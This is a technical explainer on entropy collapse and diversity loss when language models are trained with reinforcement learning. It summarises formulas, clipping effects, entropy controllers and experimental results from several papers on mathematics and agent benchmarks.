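Raising a token's logit by a small amount changes the entropy H of the next-token distribution by −p(log p + H) times that amount, where p is the token's probability. Suppose a model is choosing between three words, with H = 0.80:

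| Next word | Probability | Change in entropy if its logit rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| "so" | 70% | −0.031 |
| "but" | 20% | +0.016 |
| "now" | 10% | +0.015 |

Reinforcing a token lowers entropy if its probability is above exp(−H), which is 45% here, and raises entropy if its probability is below that. Negative advantages have the opposite effects.

Adding up these effects over the whole vocabulary gives the result that Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, use to explain entropy collapse:

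ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p_i, Δz_i),

where Δz_i is the change in token i's logit. With learning rate η, Δz_i is ηp_iA_i under the plain gradient and ηA_i under the natural gradient, where A_i is the token's advantage. Entropy therefore falls when the tokens that were already probable also tend to have the higher advantages.

Although the advantages in a GRPO group average zero, the increases and decreases in entropy don't cancel, because models tend to be more confident when they are right. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model and found that answers with positive advantages were consistently more probable than answers with negative ones.

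Cui and colleagues tracked the covariance while training a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO. It stayed positive throughout, and its curve closely resembled that of the drop in entropy at each step. It was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones. It was also heavily concentrated in a small fraction of tokens. At the first step, the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

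The formula assumes that each token has its own adjustable logit. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version without this assumption. It has extra terms for pairs of tokens, since in a real network an update that favours one token also changes the logits of others.

Jin and colleagues tested the role of positive advantages by training a seven-billion-parameter model on only some of its tokens. Final entropy was 0.015 when they used tokens with positive or zero advantages, and 0.88 when they used tokens with negative or zero advantages. Ordinary GRPO ended at 0.018, so the negative advantages in a normal run did little to offset the positive ones.

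Entropy also falls faster when a program reuses its samples. In the same experiments, GRPO's entropy ended at 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Petrenko and colleagues found that GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy with two passes over each batch. RLOO, a simpler algorithm that compares each answer with the average of the others and updates once per batch, lost considerably less.

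### Does accuracy have to cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, with nothing in place to maintain entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. For each model and dataset, they could fit accuracy R to entropy H with

R = −a exp(H) + b.

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, for example, accuracy is 27% at an entropy of 0.5, 38% at 0.1 and 40% at zero. The last figure, b − a, is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and it gets there only when it has no entropy left. GRPO, RLOO and a third algorithm followed the same curve, which suggests that a and b depend on the model and the data.

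When fitted to the first 15% of training, the formula predicted the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the rest with an average error of about one percentage point. But most of the change in entropy and accuracy usually happens in that first 15%, which makes the small error less impressive.

Later work doesn't support the formula as a general law, and Cui and colleagues had warned that it might not be universal. When Jin and colleagues held a model's entropy near its starting value, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, continued to rise and overtook that of the ordinary training run. The formula also implies a strong negative correlation between accuracy and entropy. Jin and colleagues found this on a programming benchmark (−0.89), but the correlation was +0.63 on instruction following and mostly weak on mathematics.

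*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods at two model sizes and finds that entropy doesn't predict their ranking. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early on, but its seven-billion-parameter model solved 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test, compared with 77% for the highest-scoring method. So the formula describes what happens when nobody controls entropy, and its ceiling isn't a limit on what the model can learn.

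### How clipping holds back rare tokens

GRPO's upper clipping limit on the probability ratio, usually 1.2, is the same for every token, but rare tokens reach it sooner. Suppose an update raises a token's logit by 0.22:

| Probability before | Probability after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.24% | 1.24 |
| 60% | 65.1% | 1.09 |
| 90% | 91.8% | 1.02 |

Only the rare token's probability has risen past 1.2 times its starting value, so the program ignores any further positive advantage for that token in that batch. The token that started at 60% can keep rising to 72%, and the one that started at 90% can never reach its limit, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%.

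DAPO's remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. The probability of the rare token in the example can then still rise. The lower limit, unlike the upper one, raises entropy, because it stops the probability of a token with a negative advantage from falling further in that batch, which mostly protects rare tokens. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms both effects by removing one limit at a time. Entropy rose without the upper limit and fell without the lower one.

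Jin and colleagues measured how much the limits matter:

| Limits on the ratio | Final entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.80 to 1.20 (default) | 0.018 |
| 0.80 to 1.28 (Clip-Higher) | 0.539 |
| 0.72 to 1.20 | 0.016 |
| 0.88 to 1.20 | 0.047 |
| None | 0.067 |

Removing clipping altogether preserved much less entropy than Clip-Higher did, presumably because it also removed the protection for rare tokens. Clip-Higher's advantage comes from the asymmetry between the upper and lower clipping limits.

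Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, the entropy at a given position can't fall by more than 20% per batch. This is little protection over a whole run, since twenty such falls would leave about 1% of the original entropy.

Clip-Higher has no mechanism to stop entropy from rising too far. In one experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, entropy under DAPO, which uses Clip-Higher, rose out of control. Cui and colleagues found that Clip-Higher helped at first, but training then became unstable and performance declined.

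### Rounding errors

Some of the entropy loss that researchers have reported may come from rounding error. To get the ratio of new to old probability, a program subtracts the old log-probability from the new one and exponentiates the result. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software first rounds both log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits.

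For a token with a probability of 1%, the log-probability is about −4.6, and bfloat16 values near that number are 1/32 apart. Two rounding errors can therefore put the ratio off by about 3%. For a token with a probability of 90%, the steps are about 0.0005 and the error is negligible.

They prove that rounding makes the measured ratio too high on average, because exponentiating turns errors that are symmetric around zero into errors with a positive mean. Tokens then reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, which is the reverse of Clip-Higher. But the average bias is only about 0.01% for the 1% token if the errors are independent and evenly spread, so the theorem alone can't explain a large effect.

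The experimental evidence is stronger. With rounding, tokens reached the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often than with full precision. Petrenko and colleagues removed the rounding and switched training to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps. Entropy had previously collapsed in an eight-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents complete everyday tasks by operating apps, but it rose rapidly after the two changes. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed, but it means two laboratories running the same algorithm could see entropy move in opposite directions.

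### Bonuses and covariance limits

The oldest remedy is to add an entropy bonus, αH, to the objective, but α is hard to choose. When Cui and colleagues tried it, values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A value of 0.005 held entropy steady but did not outperform the other baselines.

They also tried a KL penalty towards the original model, which stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, reported more favourable results with a KL penalty, which preserved entropy and made training more stable.

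Cui and colleagues therefore proposed changing the update only for the few tokens with very high covariance. For each token in a batch, they multiply how far its log-probability is above the batch average by how far its advantage is above the average. **Clip-Cov** randomly picks tokens whose product lies between 1 and 5 (two for every 10,000 tokens in the batch) and leaves them out of the update. **KL-Cov** penalises the policy for moving away from the one that generated the batch, but only on the tokens with the highest products.

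Average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks rose as follows:

| Model size | GRPO | Clip-Higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 38.6% | 38.8% | 40.4% | 40.6% |
| 32 billion | 45.8% | 47.2% | 50.3% | 52.2% |

Other groups have had mixed results with Clip-Cov. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training an agent, reports that entropy fell slowly under Clip-Cov, from 0.73 to 0.64. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy of the methods at three billion parameters. At seven billion, the Clip-Cov run broke down. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as the model's answers grew to the length limit. Once nearly every answer fails, rewards differ too little for the model to learn much from them, and there are few high-covariance tokens to clip, so Clip-Cov could do little to help the model recover.

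Jin and colleagues compared many of the controls on one seven-billion-parameter model. The accuracy figures below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Final entropy | Accuracy per answer | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
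| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Random removal of some positive-advantage tokens | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% |
| Positive-advantage reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |

Final entropy varied thirtyfold, while accuracy per answer varied by about two percentage points. Every control improved pass@64, by roughly two to five points. Random removal nearly matched Clip-Cov on accuracy per answer, which casts some doubt on how much careful token selection adds, although Clip-Cov did better on pass@64.

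### Holding entropy at a target

The adaptive bonus in the table applies only while entropy is below a chosen value, and its coefficient grows for as long as entropy stays there. Jin and colleagues' own method, positive-advantage reweighting, multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a weight between 0 and 1. It lowers the weight by 0.05 when entropy is below the target and raises it by 0.05 otherwise.

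Petrenko and colleagues propose two controllers that by default aim for the model's entropy at the start of training. The first, REPO-R, changes each token's advantage to

A′ = A − ζ|A|L,

where L is the token's log-probability minus the average log-probability at that position. With ζ at 0.05, a rare token with L = −3 has an advantage of 1 raised to 1.15 and an advantage of −1 softened to −0.85. Rare successes therefore count for more and rare mistakes cost less. After each batch, ζ doubles if entropy is below the target and halves if it is above. If entropy stays too high, ζ turns negative and the effect reverses.

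The second controller, ADAPO, adjusts the upper clipping limit, starting from DAPO's value of 0.28. It multiplies the limit by 1.05 when entropy is too low and by 0.95 when entropy is too high, and keeps the limit between 0.2 and 0.32.

Both controllers kept entropy steady and scored higher than the methods they modify, GRPO and DAPO, on mathematics and on AppWorld. But the best AppWorld result came from RLOO with no entropy control, after Petrenko and colleagues switched to FP16. It completed 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones. RLOO is slow because sampling and training cannot run at the same time. Explicit entropy control is most useful when developers reuse samples to keep their hardware busy.

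Entrocraft, a method from Li and colleagues, controls entropy by discarding some answers and training on the rest. It drops every answer with a positive advantage when entropy is below the target range, and the answers with negative advantages when entropy is above it.

A fixed entropy target of 0.5 worked at first but became unstable after about 200,000 training samples. By then the model was getting most answers right, so the updates meant to raise entropy relied on a few wrong answers. Steadily lowering the target range from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 avoided the problem and gave the best results of the three schedules tested.

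In the main comparison, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 47.2% for GRPO, 47.0% with an entropy bonus, 47.4% with Clip-Higher, 48.2% with Clip-Cov and 53.5% with Entrocraft. Applying Entrocraft to another algorithm, GSPO, produced a smaller gain, from 47.4% to 49.8%.

A longer run shows how much of the benefit is specific to Entrocraft. The figures are accuracy on AIME 2025:

| Method | After 100,000 samples | After 400,000 samples |
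|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| Clip-Higher | 9.6% | 13.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 10.9% | 15.0% |
| Entrocraft | 13.1% | 16.2% |

Entrocraft ranked first at the end, but the two older controls gained slightly more between the two measurements, and GRPO gained nothing. Most of the improvement late in training seems to come from avoiding collapse in one way or another, with precise control adding a little more.

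### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

All of these controls act throughout training, but the alternative is to intervene only after something has gone wrong. In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web and inspects images over as many as 75 rounds of tool use. Generating the samples for one training step took 25 minutes on average after the first few steps, so continuing a stalled run would waste a lot of time.

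Tang and colleagues' program compares averages over a window of recent updates. It reports a collapse if, for several checks in a row, entropy has dropped by at least a set amount while the score for final answers has barely changed. It then restores the model and the optimiser from the last checkpoint before the drop, raises the entropy bonus to 0.005 and cuts the learning rate by a quarter. They prefer this to a permanent bonus because a model already explores plenty early in training, when extra randomness could interfere with learning what works.

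The main run was restarted from step 20 with two settings changed. By step 25, entropy had recovered and the validation score was higher than in the original continuation. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because it comes from one restart and five further steps. The restart also drew new samples, so either setting or the new samples could have helped.

A collapsed model may not always have to be restarted from an earlier checkpoint. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes models that had collapsed after training on rewards computed from their own outputs, without an external check. They were then trained with GRPO for 40 more steps. One that started these steps with an entropy of about 0.13 scored 0.148, almost the same as the 0.151 reached from an earlier checkpoint. The most collapsed model, which started with an entropy of about 0.08, did not recover.

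### Training on a second task

If low entropy harms exploration, the harm should be clearest when a model has to learn a new task. Petrenko and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, and repeated the experiment in the opposite order. Averaged over three random seeds, the models trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly in both orders, while those trained with DAPO and especially REPO-R learned it better.

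In *Continued Training with Entropy Preserving RL*, Becker, Philips and Garg (2026) of Applied Compute, a company that trains custom models, ran a similar test on a larger model. They trained it first on simulated airline and retail customer service, then on following detailed instructions. In the first phase, entropy fell from 0.24 to 0.05 under GRPO and stayed around 0.26 under REPO-R, but both models did about equally well on customer service. In the second phase, the GRPO model improved at first and then got worse, while the REPO-R model was still improving at the end.

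The two models in the second phase differed in both starting entropy and training algorithm, so comparing them cannot show whether the collapse in the first phase caused the later trouble. Training both starting points with the same algorithm would isolate the effect of the starting point.

In a third run, Becker and colleagues isolated the effect of the entropy level by starting again from the REPO-R model and raising the entropy target for the second phase from about 0.27 to 0.32. This version scored higher than ordinary REPO-R on instruction following at every evaluation from step 189 onward, and did no worse on customer service. The level of entropy during the second task therefore seems to matter even when the starting model is the same, though a single run of each kind is weak evidence.

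### What token entropy misses

Token entropy counts every choice between words equally, whether or not it affects the method. Suppose one model always solves the rectangle problem with a quadratic equation, but at ten points in a 100-token solution it chooses among four equally likely wordings. Its average token entropy is 10 × 1.39 / 100, or 0.139. A second model is equally likely to use the quadratic equation or the factor search, and always words each solution the same way. Its average is 0.69 / 100, or 0.007. By this measure the first model is twenty times as diverse, even though it uses only one method.

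The controls have the same problem, because a model can meet an entropy target by varying its phrasing, and an entropy bonus does not favour a new method over a new wording. Some positions matter more than others. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that entropy is higher at words that connect or direct steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however". But a choice between "however" and "but" adds entropy without changing the argument.

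Low entropy can also be a sign of success, for example when a model makes fewer kinds of mistakes. Tang and colleagues therefore ignore a fall in entropy while the reward is still rising.

High entropy doesn't guarantee useful exploration. The model that Jin and colleagues trained without positive advantages had the highest entropy in their comparison, but its accuracy on mathematics was 42.7%, below GRPO's 45.0%. On programming it scored 3.6%, the same as before training, while GRPO reached 12.4%.

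Petrenko and colleagues found that runs with low entropy throughout training performed worse, but runs whose entropy differed only in the last few steps performed about the same. Low entropy at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that the model explored too little earlier.

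## What trained models lose, and at which stage

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but their base models solved more when both had many attempts at each problem. The paper concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but doesn't teach it to solve new ones.

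*ProRL*, another 2025 paper, reports a different outcome for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. Training included a KL penalty, and the researchers periodically replaced the penalty's reference policy with a more recent copy of the model. The trained model had higher pass@k than the starting model across a wide range of k, and it solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The starting model had already learned from another model's reasoning traces, so the longer training and the penalty may not be the only reasons for the different outcome.

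### Gains that the total hides

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found signs of both effects in one training run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data), with eight answers per problem. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, raised pass@1 on all four tests but lowered pass@256. The last column shows their own method, described below.

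| Pass@256 | Base model | REINFORCE | Bayesian Boundary Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so REINFORCE lost one problem there. The evidence for a loss comes from the other three tests.

Yuan and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems later became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. Chance may explain part of this change. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time, and the problem may then look newly solvable in the next test even though the model hasn't changed.

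A more direct test was to train only on problems for which all eight answers were wrong. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks, whereas training only on problems with more successes could lower it. So RLVR can extend coverage at least a little. But training on failures only makes the sampled wrong answers less likely, which raises the probability of all other answers, including correct ones that the base model would have produced once in 10,000 attempts.

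As of late 2026, there is good evidence that small open models lose coverage under ordinary training recipes and that better recipes can avoid this loss. The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as a "new" solution. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so no finite number of attempts can show that the base model lacked a solution altogether. Raising a solution's probability from one in a million to one in ten is a large practical gain whether or not the solution counts as new. The studies cover models of a few billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, so they are weak evidence about what much larger training runs can discover.

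### Training on problems that are already solved

To explain the losses, Yuan and colleagues start from how pass@k depends on p, the chance that one answer is correct. For a single problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its slope with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). If p is 1/8, pass@256 is about 10⁻¹⁵ below 1. They therefore treat any problem with at least one correct answer among eight as solved for coverage, and call further training on it overtraining.

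One success in eight attempts is weaker evidence than that calculation suggests. A problem with p = 1% will produce at least one success in eight attempts about 8% of the time, and its pass@256 is 92%, which leaves some room for improvement.

The argument has a larger gap. A flat slope explains why more training on a solved problem can't improve coverage, but not why it would reduce it. The harm presumably comes from shared weights, because reinforcing a favourite method on solved problems also makes that method more likely on other problems, where it may fail. The experiment with separate groups of problems supports this. But problems with eight correct answers can't be the whole cause, because GRPO gives those answers an advantage of zero, and pass@256 on MATH-500 still fell from 96.2% to 93.0% with GRPO training.

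In practice, it is better to stop training sooner. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on OlympiadBench and MinervaMath rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of training weight on problems with seven or eight correct answers grew from 16% to 64%, so most of the later training went into problems the model already solved almost every time.

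Bayesian Boundary Gating instead weights each problem by how much its pass@k could still improve with training. It first assumes that every value of the success rate p is equally likely, updates that assumption on the eight observed results, and averages the slope of pass@k over the updated distribution. Training uses k = 16, which gives weights of about 6.0 for a problem with no correct answers, 2.1 for one, 0.7 for two and 0.2 for three. The program skips problems with four or more and reduces the reward for correct answers to 0.3.

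The method kept pass@256 at or above the base model's on all four tests but modestly lowered first-attempt accuracy. On OlympiadBench, its pass@1 was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. The method's largest gain in the table, on AIME, was three problems.

### Most of the loss can come before reinforcement learning

Those experiments applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Developers usually fine-tune a model on demonstrations first, and that stage can reduce the diversity of its outputs much more. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the loss at each stage in Olmo 3, a family of seven-billion-parameter models whose developers released the training data and intermediate checkpoints.

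The comparison covers three lines of models that start from the same base. The Think line was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teacher models. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on a broader mixture without reasoning traces. Both lines then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and then RLVR. The RL-Zero line skipped fine-tuning and DPO and went straight from the base model to RLVR.

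Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, removed any reasoning traces, and used an embedding model to compare the meanings of the final answers. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

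In the two full pipelines, RLVR had little effect on diversity on average, but its effect could be large on particular tasks. In the Instruct line, it removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. RL-Zero stayed diverse but was much less accurate, scoring between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think.

The difference between Think and Instruct suggests that learning from few teachers reduces a student model's diversity. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because Instruct began from the fine-tuned Think model. Instruct's diversity rose from 38% to 62% of the base model's level during its own supervised stage, then DPO and RLVR reduced it again. Training two copies of the base model on data that differed only in the number of teachers would test the effect directly.

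Changing the output format didn't restore the lost diversity. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first, the answers to almost every task were no more varied, and accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval, a programming test.

On creative writing prompts, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories got better even as they became more alike, with an AI judge preferring them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

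### Fewer mistakes or fewer alternatives

To separate a harmless loss of varied mistakes from a loss of alternatives, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among the correct answers only. The share of the original drop that remained was:

| Task | Share of the drop that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 83% |
| Three mathematics sets | 57–64% |
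| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

Most of the measured loss of diversity on HumanEval came from the model writing fewer incorrect programs, while most of the loss on IFEval came from correct answers becoming less varied. These estimates are rough. They can only be computed for problems with at least two correct answers, which the base model produces less often on hard problems, and embeddings are poor at distinguishing mathematical methods.

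Variety among correct answers is useful in majority voting, where a program samples several answers and keeps the most common one. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning suppressed were both right about 49% of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Voting over 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Think model. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's accuracy, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

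Losing alternatives does little harm if the model keeps the best one. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) could see which alternative survived because they had trained their models from scratch. Their training data included three sets of worked solutions, each in a recognisable format. Two were programs in different styles, and the third was ordinary prose. They then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K problems, rewarding only correct answers.

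Within the first epoch, a 150-million-parameter model went from mixing formats to using TinyGSM almost exclusively, a format that solves each problem with a short program. Accuracy rose most during this switch. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the same data settled on prose instead and ended up more accurate. In most runs, the model settled on the format that had been most accurate at the start, so much of this narrowing was useful selection.

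Reinforcement learning can make a model converge on the less accurate format. Before reinforcement learning, one small model wrote 62% of its solutions in the style of OpenMathInstruct1, the other program format, and 28% in the TinyGSM style. During reinforcement learning, it switched to TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the original training data. The new model started with a similar mixture, and its TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, but it converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and finished with lower accuracy than the first model. This is premature convergence in the strict sense, because the model dropped a better method that was available to it. Neither the starting proportions nor the starting accuracies would have predicted this outcome.

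Raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced the loss of diversity. The model still produced some prose solutions, reached about the same pass@1, and avoided the late decline in pass@64 seen at the lower weight.

Narrowing is harmless when the method that remains works at least as well on every problem the model will face and nobody will need the other methods later. A pass@k below the base model's is evidence that the first condition fails. The second is harder to check in advance. The models that Petrenko and colleagues trained with GRPO learned one task well and then struggled with the next, which no test on the first task would have revealed.

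### Losing the ability to take another view

A model may also be unable to produce an alternative when asked for one. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied this using questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable actions, such as one favouring the individual and one favouring the group. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to choose one side consistently. At each checkpoint, they asked the questions neutrally and then with an instruction to answer from one side or the other.

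Within a small fraction of the first epoch of supervised training, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. Developers may want a strong default like this, but with further training the models also became worse at following instructions to take the other side, including on topics absent from the training data. The same happened with RLHF and DPO, and the decline was greater when the KL penalty was weaker.

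Dierking and colleagues tested whether the models were refusing to take the other side or had become unable to identify it. They asked which of the two actions expressed a given view, without asking the model to adopt that view. On most questions where steering failed, the model could also no longer match the view to the action. Further fine-tuning on this matching task alone restored much of the ability to follow instructions and mostly preserved the trained default.

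So the loss is at least partly repairable, and a developer can give a model a firm default without causing it. The setting is more extreme than ordinary training, since every example pushed towards the same side. The models' free writing was also more robust than their choices between options. Some models that no longer selected the opposing action could still argue for it in their own words, though more training weakened this ability too.

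### When accuracy collapses as well

In some long runs, first-attempt accuracy itself falls abruptly after improving. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) observed this in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* with Qwen and Phi models trained with GRPO and several of its variants, including versions with a divergence penalty. They attribute the drop to the loss of strategies, which they define by how training on one answer affects another.

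Let U_i be the gradient of answer i's log-probability with respect to the model's weights. Reinforcing answer j, with advantage A_j and learning rate η, moves the weights by ηA_jU_j. To first order, this changes the log-probability of answer i by

ηA_j K_ij, where K_ij = U_i · U_j.

If the coupling K_ij between answers i and j is positive, reinforcing one also reinforces the other. Two answers count as neighbours if their coupling is positive and their couplings with every other sampled answer are the same to within a tolerance ε. A strategy is a group of answers that all have the same neighbours.

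The definition doesn't depend on what the answers say, but it matches human ideas of method reasonably well. When Huang, Xu and Li had a language model sort correct solutions to MATH-500 problems by method, pairs of solutions that used the same method were much more strongly coupled than pairs that used different methods.

They explain the collapse with two theorems. According to the concentration theorem, one strategy for each question soon takes nearly all the probability and keeps it for about 1/η updates, which is a million at their learning rate. According to the capacity theorem, a model with accuracy P on N test questions needs at least roughly m × N^(P−γ) usable strategies in total, where m is the smallest number of strategies that any question had at the start and γ is the chance that a strategy for one question produces the right answer to another. They argue that if training keeps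 removing strategies and accuracy requires them, accuracy must eventually fall.

The proof of the concentration theorem adds up the probabilities of the answers in each strategy to get an equation much like replicator dynamics. It then treats the advantages and couplings as fixed and tracks the average advantage, weighted by each strategy's probability. Because this average tends to rise at a rate given by the squared length of the policy gradient and has an upper limit, the proof concludes that one strategy must take over.

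But the policy gradient is zero for any policy that is always right, whether it uses one strategy or five. The proof excludes this case by assuming that two strategies almost never have exactly equal advantages, but with a right-or-wrong reward, any two strategies that always reach the right answer do. The theorem leaves out the case where a loss of diversity most needs explaining. As stated, the theorem also applies at any small tolerance ε. When ε is small enough, every distinct text is its own strategy, so the theorem implies that the model would give the same answer word for word every time.

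The two proofs also imply different rates of change in the model. For answers of 1,000 tokens and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the proof of the capacity theorem gives a KL divergence from the starting policy of around 10⁻⁶ early in training. The concentration theorem implies that, in the same period, the model goes from four equally likely strategies to one with 90% of the probability, which requires a divergence of about 0.95. Huang, Xu and Li attribute the collapse in accuracy to the conflict between their theorems, but the conflict could equally mean that one of the approximations is wrong.

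Even if both theorems held, they wouldn't establish that a lack of strategies caused the observed collapses in accuracy, because the capacity bound is too weak. For 500 questions that each start with four equally likely strategies, with γ set to zero and the constant from the proof, 80% accuracy requires about 185 strategies in total. A model with only one strategy left for each question still has 500.

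### A warning index and the limits of a fixed penalty

Tracking strategies during training would take too much computation, so Huang, Xu and Li propose the Mirrored Entanglement Index. For a group of G answers, it is

‖Σ v_i‖² / Σ ‖v_i‖²,

where v_i is the gradient of answer i's log-probability with respect to the model's outputs just before the softmax. The index is 1 when the gradients are unrelated and G when they are identical. From measurements on two Qwen models before RLVR, they set the alarm at 1.013. In GRPO runs, the index passed this level early, before its final surge and the fall in accuracy.

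An early warning is useful only if healthy runs don't also trigger it. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, Huang, Xu and Li expect that strategies can concentrate without accuracy collapsing, because different questions share the same few answers. The warning would be misleading there. Their proof also shows only that similar output gradients imply similar weight gradients, but a warning that detects every collapse would need the converse.

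They also prove that no fixed divergence penalty can always prevent concentration. They consider the KL penalty and one based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and can't exceed log 2. If the best strategy starts at 25%, their formulas guarantee that it reaches 95% once its reward exceeds every other strategy's by about 4β with the standard KL penalty, 15β with the forward version, or 14β with Jensen–Shannon. This agrees with the earlier calculations for single answers with unequal rewards, but it doesn't apply to good strategies that earn the same reward.

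### Mesh Learning

Huang, Xu and Li's remedy is Mesh Learning. Before training, a stronger language model writes four short hints for each problem, each suggesting a different method without doing any of the calculation. The model being trained answers separately under each hint. An added term in the objective compares how much the log-probability of correct answers under each hint has risen since training began. It holds back methods that have gained faster than the rest and favours those that have lagged, much as the conditional KL penalty of Huang, Yan and colleagues does for individual answers. At test time the model gets no hints and proposes a method itself.

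The accuracies below are averages over four answers per problem for Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model:

| Method | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% | 38.9% |
| GRPO with hints only | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% | 37.8% |
| GRPO with Jensen–Shannon penalty | 40.0% | 43.3% | 81.8% | 44.8% |
| DAPO | 43.3% | 40.8% | 84.3% | 44.5% |
| GSPO | 41.6% | 38.3% | 79.8% | 45.8% |
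| Mesh Learning | 56.7% | 48.3% | 86.8% | 47.9% |

Hints alone didn't help, so the balancing term seems to matter. Mesh Learning also reached 56.4% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 52.2% for DAPO. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gains over the best alternative were smaller, at 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points.

The largest gain, on AIME 2026, amounts to 16 more correct answers out of 120, spread over only 30 problems. Part of it may come from finishing within the evaluation's limit of 8,192 tokens, since in the case studies Mesh Learning produced shorter reasoning than ordinary RLVR, which sometimes repeated itself without reaching an answer. The coverage results are more striking. With 128 attempts per problem, Mesh Learning led all the other methods by 32.6 percentage points on AIME 2026 and 28.8 on AIME 2025.

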